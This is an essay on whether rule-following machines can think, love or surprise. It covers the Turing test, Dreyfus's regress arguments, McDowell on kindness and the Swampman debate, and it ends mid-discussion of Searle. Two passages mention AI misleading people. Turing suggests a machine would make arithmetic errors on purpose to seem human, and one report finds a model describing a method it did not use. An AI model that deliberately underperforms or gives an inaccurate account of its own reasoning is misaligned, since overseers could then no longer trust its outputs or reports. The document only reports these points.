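# Can a Rule-Following Machine Show Compassion, Love or Unpredictability? Rules, Simulation and the Turing Test

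## The Turing test and what is meant by rules and simulation

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since. Much of the argument is about what a machine could never do, however well it conversed. Some sceptics argue that a machine only follows rules, so it cannot cope with cases its rules leave out, love or feel for anyone, or truly surprise its builders. Others accept that a machine can converse well but say that it is only simulating thought, and that this does not make it a mind, just as simulating weather does not make a computer model weather.

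These doubts are older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage from René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that gives two sure signs for telling a machine from a man. The first, which is close to a Turing test, is that a machine could never arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. The second is that a machine could not act well in every situation. Descartes thought it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, and no machine could have enough of them for all the contingencies of life, whereas reason is a "universal instrument".

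### The imitation game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can say the same. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice.

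Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In his introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) points out that the original game therefore sets the standard for scoring, so the machine does well if it causes about as many mistakes as a man pretending to be a woman. Copeland thinks it unlikely that the machine must impersonate a woman too, as some readers have concluded, because Turing later gave the other part to a man and elsewhere spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. The usual modern form of the test has one person, one machine and a judge.

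The judge may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, reports that in a BBC radio discussion of 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The judge may not look at the witnesses, touch them or demand a practical demonstration. Turing counted this as a merit because he did not want to penalise a machine for being unable to shine in beauty competitions.

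Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. (Guessing would give 50 per cent.) He meant these numbers as a prediction about the state of computing, though people often treat them as the pass mark. In the 1952 broadcast, he predicted a wait of "at least 100 years" for a game with no questions barred.

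Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He told his radio audience explicitly that he did not want to define thinking, although several later writers have described the game as a definition. Copeland finds support for Turing's statement in the paper itself, where Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it was so unlike a man. A definition of thinking would have to include that machine, but a criterion need not, just as breathing unaided shows that someone is alive even though a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another thinker that would fail, a machine too scrupulous to lie, which the judge could identify by asking whether it was a machine. On Turing's view, then, success gives good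 grounds for crediting a player with intelligence, but failure shows very little about whether the player is intelligent.

### The things a machine will never do

Nearly half of Turing's 1950 paper covers nine objections and his replies to them. For the fifth, he collected examples of what people say no machine will ever do. These include being kind, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, having as much diversity of behaviour as a man, and enjoying strawberries and cream. The list also includes "fall in love" and "do something really new".

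That list covers most of this report's subject. Some of the items are abilities that an observer could check, such as learning from experience. Others are harder to classify, because a machine might behave kindly without any felt experience. Turing noticed this difficulty and remarked that these complaints are often a disguised form of the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's objection that a mechanism could "artificially signal" pleasure or grief but could not feel them.

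### Three senses of "following a rule"

The word "rule" has at least three meanings, and the differences between them matter for everything the sceptics say about machines. A lorry loaded with stones and waiting at a red traffic light can illustrate these differences.

A small roadside computer controls the traffic lights. Its program contains steps such as "when the timer reaches zero, switch from red to green". Each step is an *instruction*, which the machine carries out without consulting or interpreting it. If the machine fails to carry one out, it has broken down rather than disobeyed. In Turing's day an instruction might be the number 6809430217, in which the last two digits select addition and the others give the storage positions of the two numbers to add. Turing wrote that the part of the computer that executes the steps in order is "so constructed that this necessarily happens".

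The lorry driver follows the *precept* "stop at a red light". She can state it, teach it, wonder whether it applies, and break it. If her passenger is bleeding to death and the road is clear, she may well decide that she ought to break it. Such a case is an *exception*, in which applying a generally good rule gives the wrong result. Turing called precepts "rules of conduct" and used traffic lights as his example, asking what a driver should do if a fault made red and green appear together.

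A stone that drops off the back of a moving lorry falls to the road as physics predicts. It conforms to a *law of behaviour*, a regularity that describes what a thing does whether or not the thing represents it. *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981) has a character remark that a thrown stone "doesn't know anything about parabolas". The stone also cannot break the law, because if stones began to fall differently, physicists would have to correct the law. People have laws of behaviour too, and Turing's example was "if you pinch him he will squeak".

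One thing can follow rules in more than one of these senses. The driver brakes because of a precept, while her nerves and muscles conform to laws of physiology. The same list of steps can also be a different kind of rule depending on who or what uses it. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by hand, and Turing imagined this clerk working from a book of rules with "no authority to deviate" from them. The rules are precepts for the clerk, who reads them and could still deviate, but they become instructions when copied into a machine's store.

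The claim that a machine only follows rules is ambiguous. Every digital computer executes instructions, but it is a separate question whether it can also follow precepts, and another whether it can do anything beyond the precepts that somebody wrote for it. Turing suspected that one popular argument against thinking machines confused precepts with laws of behaviour.

### What rules a language model follows

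The dispute now centres on large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them rather than writing out what they should say. Training starts with a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers, with an adjustable number called a weight on each connection between units. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it compute a probability for every possible next word or word-part, and compares the result with the word that actually came next. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct word more probable. After a very large number of these corrections, the network predicts text well. Further training, in which people or other models rate its replies, enables it to hold a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts these models with older software because they learn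 from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions".

During a conversation the weights normally stay fixed. The computer converts the text so far into numbers, then multiplies and adds through the layers to calculate a probability for each possible next word. It picks a word, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each of these operations is an instruction in the same sense as the traffic-light controller's instructions, but the program has no line such as "if the user is grieving, offer sympathy".

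Precepts do play a part in training, though. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a "constitution" for its models in January 2026 which favours "good values and judgment over strict rules". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce example texts and rank replies, and that it includes some hard constraints, among them a ban on helping with biological weapons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic wanted its models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". The document helps to set the model's weights, but the running program does not look it up as a separate list of rules. When a business adds written instructions before a conversation, the model processes them as more text, using the same arithmetic.

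The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. It reports two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook rule of carrying the one, which was a poor guide to the mechanism. The account of the two paths may be incomplete, because the tracing method captures only part of what happens inside a model, even on short prompts.

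### Simulation and instantiation

A simulation reproduces chosen features of a process in order to imitate, study or predict it. For example, a computer model of a hurricane represents pressure and wind speed as numbers but produces no wind or rain. An instantiation is a real case of the process. A pocket calculator that shows 95 for 36 plus 59 has really added the two numbers. People disagree about whether a computer that seems to think is more like the hurricane model or the calculator.

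A dialogue by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter states the opposing views compactly. The speakers are three students in a coffeehouse. Chris studies physics, Pat biology and Sandy philosophy. Their names leave their sex open, perhaps as a small joke about the game on which Turing based his test.

Chris likes artificial intelligence but thinks that its advocates underrate the human mind, and cannot imagine a computer writing a Proust novel. Chris objects that a simulated hurricane does not flood the floor of the machine room. Chris also complains that the Turing test measures only the machine's outward behavior, and sees no reason why something could not think while feeling nothing.

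Pat's doubts are more visceral. Pat associates consciousness with "soft, warm bodies" and thinks people have a sort of flame in them that flickers unpredictably, while computers do only what they are told. Pat also finds it more credible that other human beings think because all people come from DNA and share a deep biological history. In the dialogue, this common origin serves as evidence of thought. On a stronger view, thought is *origin-dependent* in the way a banknote's genuineness is, since even an exact copy is not genuine if the bank did not issue it.

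Sandy defends the test by asking whether a computer's calculations are fake too, if everything that happens in a computer is mere simulation. A program that simulated a schoolchild doing sums would include careless slips and doodles on the paper, but a cash register can calculate without them. Pat disputes even this, replying that there is "no understanding going on in there". Sandy sees thought as an abstract pattern that already occurs in billions of physically different brains and could occur in some other medium. This is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system's material or history. Sandy also believes that emotion comes automatically with the ability to think.

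The speakers do more than argue fixed positions, however. Pat readily calls a dog's sadness real. Sandy denies that any program of 1981 thinks and expects a long wait for one that does. In a postscript, Hofstadter called himself "an unabashed pusher of the validity of the Turing Test".

Sceptics of one kind or another make the following claims, and defenders of thinking machines reject them:

- A machine can learn an exception to a rule only if somebody gives it another rule.
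- Human thought owes its character to where it came from, so nothing with a different origin can do more than simulate it.
- Parts that blindly carry out instructions cannot add up to a flexible mind.
- A system governed by rules can never be truly unpredictable.
- A machine may act kindly or lovingly, but it cannot have compassion or love.
- Simulating human thought on a computer does not explain how people think.

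Many of the defenders make a claim of their own, which the sceptics deny: that a machine able to pass the Turing test thinks.

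## The argument that rules can never cover the exceptions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the fullest defence of the claim that rules can never cover the exceptions. In the 1960s he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Marvin Minsky and other researchers were trying to write down what an intelligent machine would need to know. Their programs stored explicit facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and perhaps a million for great intelligence. Dreyfus (1972) replied in *What Computers Can't Do* that the number of elements was not the problem.

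One of Dreyfus's examples is the remark "The idea is in the pen", made in a conversation about promising authors. An idea can't literally be in a pen, but the listener notices the oddity and understands the remark anyway. A machine with rules about which objects fit into fountain pens, playpens and pigpens would have to reject the sentence or guess. Dreyfus saw two ways to help it. Programmers could supply all the rules beforehand, including rules for breaking rules, or the machine could fail, receive the right answer and revise its rules. He thought the first was hopeless because a speaker could break the new rules too and still make sense. He thought the second would mean that machines "must always trail behind men".

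### The birthday kite

Children's stories caused the same trouble. In the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) took an example from the computer scientist Eugene Charniak, who wanted a program to answer questions about a story as well as a four-year-old can. In the story, Penny and Janet go to the store to buy presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to get a kite, but Penny tells her not to because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back".

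Grammatically, "it" should refer to the last kite mentioned, which is the one Jack already owns, but any four-year-old knows that Penny means the new one. Programmers can supply some of what the story leaves out by giving the machine a "frame", a data structure that lists what usually happens on a certain kind of occasion. A birthday-party frame would include the facts that guests bring presents for the person whose birthday it is and usually buy them in shops. To work out which kite goes back, the program also needs something like the rule that nobody wants two of the same thing.

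Dreyfus asked where the programmer should put this rule, since it does not seem to belong with birthday parties, household objects or gifts in particular. Worse, the rule is false. Jack would be glad of a second dollar bill, and probably of more marbles or another cookie. The programmer can add an exception for money, marbles and cookies, but then some children have too many marbles already, and one giant cookie is plenty. (Unless the birthday is the Cookie Monster's.)

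Betting on horses gives the same result with adults. A bettor can usually go by the horse's age, its record, its jockey and the competition, but now and then the race depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes at length, added the example of a jockey whose mother died yesterday. Both argued that a person who comes across such a fact can see that it matters, though neither thought that human bettors know everything. A machine might well have stored the fact that bereaved people often do less than their best, but not under horse racing, because it bears on countless other things as well. If the machine instead retrieved everything connected with men and horses, Taylor said, it would get "all facts about centaurs".

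### Two regresses

These examples suggest that no one could ever finish adding exceptions. Dreyfus took a second argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, about what it takes to apply a rule at all. Both arguments involve an infinite regress, but they reach different conclusions.

The regress of exceptions goes like this:

1. Any everyday rule short enough to state, such as "nobody wants two of the same present", gives the wrong result in some cases.
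2. A programmer can deal with those cases by adding a condition, such as "except money and marbles".
3. The condition is another everyday rule, so it has exceptions of its own.
4. Any fact at all may matter in some situation, so no finite list of conditions can cover every exception in advance.
5. A machine that has only such a list to go on will therefore make mistakes that a person with ordinary common sense would avoid.

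An obvious fix is to tell the machine what kind of situation it is in, so that it can use the rules for that situation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that no program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in a story where little John finds his toy box and we read that "the box was in the pen". Minsky proposed giving the program some facts about the sizes of things. Dreyfus observed that if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, "pen" may mean a fountain pen. The size of the box matters in both cases, but the situation determines how it affects the meaning.

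Dreyfus thought that recognising the situation was no easier. A knife is cutlery at dinner, a surgical tool in an operating theatre and a weapon in a fight. To recognise a dinner, the machine must know which features count, such as what people are doing, and which don't, such as how many insects are in the room. To know that, it must already know that this is a social occasion, which it must also recognise by its features. The programmer must therefore either keep supplying wider contexts for ever or find a widest context that the machine doesn't need to recognise. Dreyfus thought that the only candidate was human life itself, which people take for granted because they live it, and he doubted that anyone could state it explicitly for a machine.

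The regress of application starts from a different place:

1. Before a person can act on a rule, she has to know what it requires in the present case.
2. Suppose that all intelligent action comes from following rules. Then this knowledge must come from a second rule, which tells her how to apply the first.
3. She also has to know what the second rule requires, which takes a third rule, and so on.
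4. She could then never act on any rule, because she would have to apply infinitely many others first.
5. People do act on rules, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

The *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), class notes on his work, gives an everyday example. A rule for recognising plants will mention leaves and bark, so it needs rules for recognising those, which will mention further things. Eventually a person must recognise something without a rule. But if she can do that, perhaps she recognises the plant without one too.

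Lewis Carroll had published a version about logic in 1895, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this as a third premise but still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three with the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end. His mistake is to treat a rule of inference as another premise, when at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding one.

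In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a number series on the order "add 2", practising on numbers up to 1000. When his teacher asks him to go further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers don't prove him wrong, since he might have understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The teacher can explain the order, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Anyone can interpret a rule so that whatever he does agrees with it. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in practice when they obey the rule or go against it. They acquire it through training in a shared custom.

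"Add 2" has no exceptions, so the first regress does not affect it, yet Wittgenstein's pupil still misapplies it. Conversely, a shop's computer could apply "no two presents alike" to Jack's wish list without any problem of interpretation and still be wrong about the marbles.

### What matters before any rule

Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how people find their way without relying on rules alone. Both philosophers had tried to describe experience as it is for someone busy with something. On this view, certain things strike people as important from the start, because people have bodies and needs and are always already in some situation. They do not first take in neutral facts and then work out which of them matter. Someone surrounded by thugs, for example, sees a bulging pocket as a threat. The bettor who notices the death of the jockey's mother has a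 general sense of what it is to strain to win, and of what can spoil the effort, without having stored each possible mishap separately.

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, describes a person who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes like neither, and the drinker wants to spit it out. Once he thinks of milk, he recognizes the taste and can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour. A grasp of the whole thus comes before the details and affects how they seem. In the same way, a haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who believes it is fresh. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to do the opposite and build the whole from details it had recorded separately.

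Dreyfus also distinguished human needs from the goals that programmers give to machines. A programmer states a goal explicitly, and the machine checks its progress against it at set points. A need may be vague until something satisfies it. In Dreyfus's example, a man who falls in love with a particular woman comes to need her, though he did not before, and sees himself as having lacked her all along. Other things in his life then matter to him in new ways. No list of goals drawn up beforehand could have included this need. Dreyfus concluded that a digital machine could not simulate such needs because it can only pass from one determinate state to another.

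Dreyfus later added an account of skill, which he owed to his brother Stuart. Beginners follow rules. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, and a new chess player exchanges pieces whenever the ones he captures are worth more than the ones he loses. With practice the driver starts to go by the sound of the engine, and eventually she changes gear without thinking. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, saw no reason to suppose that the beginner's rules play any part in what the expert does. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) wrote that assuming the rules must still be at work unconsciously is like assuming that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels now rides on invisible ones. On this account the expert does not need a list of exceptions, because she is no longer applying the rule.

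### From common sense to kindness

The philosopher John McDowell made a similar claim about moral character in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), using kindness as his main example. He argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge, unlike the instinct that makes a lioness defend her cubs. But he thought no code of conduct could fully capture this knowledge. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote it, and even if she had not changed her mind since writing it.

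McDowell took from Aristotle the idea that general statements about how to behave hold only for the most part. Dreyfus had also appealed to Aristotle, who wrote that no formula determines how far a man may go wrong before he deserves blame, and that we have to judge each case by perception.

"Comfort someone who is crying" is a good rule, but a colleague in tears in a corridor may want above all to pass unnoticed, and then the kind thing is to look away. If she has been alone all week and hopes somebody will ask what is wrong, the kind thing is to ask. This is an exception to an exception, as with the kite, but here a mistake hurts someone. In McDowell's account, kind people differ from others in which of the many facts about a case they see as salient, and he did not think a further rule could tell them which fact that should be.

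An opponent might say that anyone who is consistently kind must be following some general principle, even if she can't state it. McDowell replied with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to "add 2". Even here, no formula in the mind guarantees that a person will go on as others do. People agree about the next number partly because their training has led them to find the same steps natural. McDowell thought that if this is enough for consistency in arithmetic, it is mere prejudice to demand a formula behind kindness.

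If he was right, a programmer could not make a machine kind by giving it a rule book, however thick. This is a serious objection to one way of building a kind machine, but it is about precepts. Kind people learn kindness from a finite number of examples, and they have finite brains, so some finite physical arrangement can evidently have the sensitivity that McDowell described. His argument supplies no reason to think that only a brain could be arranged in that way. (Whether a machine that treated the colleague tactfully would care about her is a separate question.)

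### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's position four years before the book came out. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) was an impolite reply to papers of 1965 and 1967. Papert reported with some relish that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of the papers was in press. He also said that his maiden Aunt Agatha shared Dreyfus's conclusions but gave her reasons honestly, which were that machines "do not love and they do not make jokes".

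Papert made some good objections amid the abuse. He complained that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry in turn, and concluded that the search would take too long for any digital computer. Step 4 of the regress of exceptions is open to the same complaint. Perhaps nobody can list every exception beforehand, but it does not follow that a machine has no other way of dealing with them.

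Papert also found the word "infinite" intolerably vague when Dreyfus applied it to human abilities. He called the result the "superhuman human fallacy", which means describing people as more capable than they are and then comparing machines with that description. People miss exceptions too, as when they give unwanted presents or lose money on horses. The question is how well a given machine copes, and with how much memory and computing power, but Papert found "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'" in Dreyfus's account.

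Papert's third objection concerns introspection. Much of Dreyfus's case rests on what thinking feels like to the thinker, who is not aware of following rules when she understands an odd remark or finds a chess move. Papert answered that such impressions reveal little about the mechanism. For example, a clear blue sky looks smooth even though the eye detects it with separate cells.

Dreyfus answered some of this criticism in his 1972 book. He conceded that a machine would not need to store infinitely many facts, since it could derive new ones from a finite stock. He also admitted that his objections from experience were "plausible, but not necessarily convincing" to people who believed that rules must underlie that experience. He meant the regress arguments to persuade those people, because these arguments do not depend on how thinking feels.

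### Where the regresses stop

The regress of application does not arise for a machine that simply executes an instruction. A clerk who reads "add these two numbers" could misunderstand the words, as Wittgenstein's pupil did, but a computer does not need a second rule to apply the first. The regress can arise for a system that stores its knowledge as precepts and must consult another precept to determine whether one applies. Even then, it shows only that the system must eventually act without consulting another precept, and every working computer does this.

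Dreyfus knew this, and wrote that Wittgenstein and the computer theorists must agree that there is a level at which rules are "simply applied". He thought they differed over where that level is. People stop interpreting wherever the situation makes the meaning plain. A computer always stops at fixed data, such as the holes in a punched card or the dots of a television picture, and responds to them in the same way whatever the situation. To get from the dots back to a meaningful scene, it would need rules for combining them, and the choice of rule would depend on the context. Here Dreyfus had to fall back on the regress of exceptions and contexts.

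A review of his book in The New York Review of Books describes a way around this problem. Each state of a machine follows from its program and its earlier states, but the program need not contain steps that lead inevitably to a solution. It may be designed to try strategies and learn which are useful. The machine's response to each hole in the punched card can then be completely fixed, even though nobody has decided in advance how it will handle a particular problem.

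Dreyfus made an even larger concession about physics. Turing had distinguished laws of behaviour from rules of conduct in his discussion of the faulty traffic lights, and Dreyfus accepted that there are laws of behaviour in the sense of physical laws governing the body. In principle, then, a digital computer could reproduce what a person does by solving the equations for the nervous system. But he argued that such a computer would be processing information about the chemistry of the nerves, not the information the person was dealing with, and that the calculation might be too large for any computer that physics allows. Both objections count against Minsky's hope of finding rules for thought at the level of facts and goals. But if a computer could cope with exceptions by solving the equations, then executing instructions does not in itself prevent a machine from coping with them.

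The remaining argument, the regress of exceptions, is better as a forecast than as a proof. The kite rule has exceptions, and so do the exceptions, but three layers don't show that there must be infinitely many. Dreyfus acknowledged in 1992 that no one had proved it impossible to produce general intelligence from facts and rules. He claimed only that the attempt had reached a dead end and that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed. Minsky, on the other side of the debate, gave his view some support. Minsky had once announced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken.

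The forecast also applies only to machines that rely entirely on a list of precepts. In 1972 that seemed to cover the whole field. Dreyfus considered giving a computer a baby's reflexes and letting it learn, and he allowed that this "might be a way out", but he knew of nobody trying it and could not see how fixed reflexes would become flexible judgement. By 1992 he welcomed neural networks as an alternative to rules, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do. The sceptics claim that a machine can learn an exception only by being given another rule. Their claim therefore assumes that a machine can learn only by receiving precepts, and neither regress establishes this.

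## The argument that thought depends on its origin

Some sceptics would still object to a machine that learned exceptions without being given rules, because of where the machine came from. In Hofstadter's coffeehouse dialogue, Sandy thinks it is shallow to treat a human body as a sign of thought, since a shop mannequin looks human too. Pat answers that the body is still evidence, because it reveals the biological history people share.

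Pat's view is the first of three claims that are easy to run together:

- A human origin is evidence of thought. There is better reason to believe that something thinks if it came into being as people do.
- A human history is necessary for some human abilities. Nobody could write moving music, for example, without having lived.
- The right origin is part of what makes a state a thought. A state with the wrong history is not a thought, however closely it resembles one.

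Pat says only that it is easier to believe something thinks if it has a human origin, so a thinking machine would not refute Pat. A single machine that had the relevant ability but no human past would refute the claim that the ability requires such a past. No performance could refute the claim that the right origin is part of thought, because under that claim even a perfect performance by something with the wrong origin is not thinking.

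### Common origin as evidence

Sandy objects that Pat's evidence is all indirect and that conversation supplies direct evidence. But Pat's inference is sensible. We each know firsthand only that we ourselves think, and other people resemble us in ancestry, anatomy and upbringing. A machine lacks this support, but that doesn't show that it cannot think, just as having seen only birds fly doesn't show that a balloon cannot.

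Origin also affects how strongly a conversation counts as evidence. When a man says that his tooth aches, the most likely explanation is usually that it does. A language model was trained on many sentences about toothache, and it may produce the same words because they are a probable continuation of the text. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence of pain when it comes from the model. This supports Pat's position, but the point depends only on what caused the words, and researchers could investigate that directly if they understood the model's mechanism well enough.

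### A man without a past

The American philosopher Donald Davidson went much further than Pat in his essay "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). He started from Hilary Putnam's idea that a word's meaning depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where people drink a liquid that looks just like water but is a different substance, which Davidson calls "twater". A woman on Earth and her physical double on Twin Earth each look at a glass and say that it contains water. The first is talking about water and the second about twater, because each learned the word from the liquid around her. If they are sincere, they also believe different things, although nothing inside them differs.

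Davidson then told his own story, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

Davidson insisted that he and Swampman still differed. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean "house" by the sound he makes, because he did not learn it in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson could not see how Swampman meant anything by his sounds or had any thoughts.

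It is hard to deny that some mental states depend on their origin. Nobody can remember a wedding they did not attend, however vivid their impression of it, and loving a particular person may likewise need a shared past. Davidson takes a bolder step by extending the claim from remembering and recognising to thought in general, because people identify thoughts partly by what caused them. Later in the essay he compared thoughts with sunburn. Two patches of skin may be exactly alike, but only the one that the sun burned is sunburnt. Sunburn is a state of the skin, but it also depends on its origin, just as whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from.

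This does not rule out thinking machines. Davidson says in a footnote that he is not suggesting that "an object accidentally or artificially created could not think". Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history that would connect his sounds with things in the world. Living in the house for a while would give him such a history with a house, and a robot could acquire one in the same way.

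### Millikan on function

Three years before Davidson's essay appeared, the philosopher Ruth Millikan described a similar double, formed when stray molecules happened to come together. She held that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) explains that Davidson's reason concerned what Swampman had missed in his personal life, whereas hers mainly concerned his lack of an evolutionary history.

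Her argument depends on an account of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals survive and pass on their hearts. A heart that cannot pump is therefore defective, while one that pumped silently would not be. On this account, an organ's function depends on why organs of that type survived, so an organ without a history has no function.

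Millikan applies this to the brain. Human heads contain organs that are adaptations for forming concepts, settling beliefs and removing contradictions, so a person can use them correctly or incorrectly. Swampman's head contains no adaptations. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, she says, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Nothing determines whether he is using it correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and she concludes that he does not think.

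Unlike Swampman, a machine is built for a purpose. For a language model, a training program also repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the correct next word more probable. The weights therefore have their current values because of what they do, and the model can go wrong by the standard of predicting the correct word. This gives the model some history of function, though predicting words is not obviously the right function for having beliefs about the world.

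### Replies to Davidson and Millikan

One reply is that the dispute is only about a word. Millikan states it fairly, using William James's story of some campers who walk round a tree to get a better look at a squirrel. The squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, with its belly always towards them. The campers have been to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. "Going round" something usually involves both, so usage does not settle whether the campers, who did only one, have gone round the squirrel.

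A man's thought of his wife likewise involves several things that normally occur together: an evolved brain, a personal history with her, a certain arrangement of nerves, and a tendency to respond to her and not to other people. Swampman has the arrangement of nerves and arguably the tendency, but he has neither the evolutionary history nor the personal one. Perhaps people could choose whether to call his states thoughts.

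Millikan answers that a science needs groups whose members are alike for a reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same stock of genes and natural selection removes most harmful changes. Human beings form a group of this type. Swampman also resembles Davidson for a good reason, their shared inner structure, but that puts him in a group of two. He has no connection with the rest of humanity that would explain why he is like them. Millikan accepts that one can infer that Swampman salivates, since humans do, Davidson is human and Swampman is his double. But she says that this inference holds by logic, without any empirical connection between humans as such and Swampman.

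Her answer is better at explaining why psychology works for humans than at showing that Swampman does not think. A surgeon could set his broken arm like anyone else's, and his friends could predict that he would come to dinner if he had said he would. They may reasonably feel that the resemblance matters more than the reason for it.

Others divide a thought into two parts. One part, called narrow content, depends only on what is inside the thinker. The other part, what the thought refers to, may depend on surroundings or history. On this view, Swampman shares the narrow content of Davidson's thoughts, which explains why he walks to Davidson's house and puts the key in the door. Davidson reports that Putnam thought it "absurd" to suppose that people in relevantly similar physical states could differ psychologically. Davidson rejected the division. He thought a belief is a state of the body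 that people ordinarily identify by its causes, so there is no need for a second, purely inner belief behind it.

A more ambitious reply is that Swampman's thoughts refer even without a history, because his present dispositions connect them with things. He is disposed to form certain beliefs when he sees or hears Davidson's wife, and hardly ever otherwise, so those beliefs are about her. Millikan spends much of her paper attacking this view. Swampman will sometimes make mistakes, as when he sees her sister Elise in the garden and takes Elise for her. What he actually responds to is therefore a poor guide to what he means. A defender must appeal to what he would respond to in other conditions, and Millikan asks which conditions count. If Davidson's wife wore a perfect disguise, he would fail to recognise her. If her lookalike moved from Australia to Berkeley, he would respond to the lookalike.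 Other possible conditions include wearing glasses, looking through a telescope and walking among mechanical rabbits at Disneyland.

Even if only normal conditions count, what is normal for using a concept depends on how its owner acquired it. Millikan, for example, learned to tell beeches from elms at some distance, but Putnam could not tell them apart. Swampman did not acquire his concepts at all. Millikan concludes that only history can fix reference.

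This is a difficulty for anyone who holds that Swampman's thoughts have perfectly definite objects on his first day. His defenders can instead say that it is somewhat indefinite at first whether he is thinking of Davidson's wife or of her Australian lookalike, and that it becomes more definite as he deals with one and not the other. That brings them close to Davidson, who also thought that Swampman needed time, though they disagree with Davidson about what to call Swampman's states until then.

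(Some biologists deny that Swampman is possible, because large organic molecules don't form when their parts merely collide. Millikan suggests making him by running the decay of a corpse backwards. She notes that he would then also be running backwards when he emerged, and would in due course produce fresh hamburgers.)

### Fires and hurricanes in a computer

The simulation argument is about what a computer does when it runs a program, whatever the computer's past. John Searle stated it forcefully in The New York Review of Books in 1982, when he reviewed an anthology edited by Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He attributed to them the view that a mind is a program, so anything running the right program with the right inputs and outputs must have a mind.

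Searle used thirst as an example because physiologists know something about how it works. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. This makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. A computer could simulate each of these steps and then print "Boy, am I thirsty!", but Searle thought this would give nobody any reason to believe the computer was thirsty. A simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and simulated lactation doesn't produce milk. He then imagined running the thirst program on millions of old beer cans, with levers and windmills to bang them together, until one popped up with "I am thirsty" written on it.

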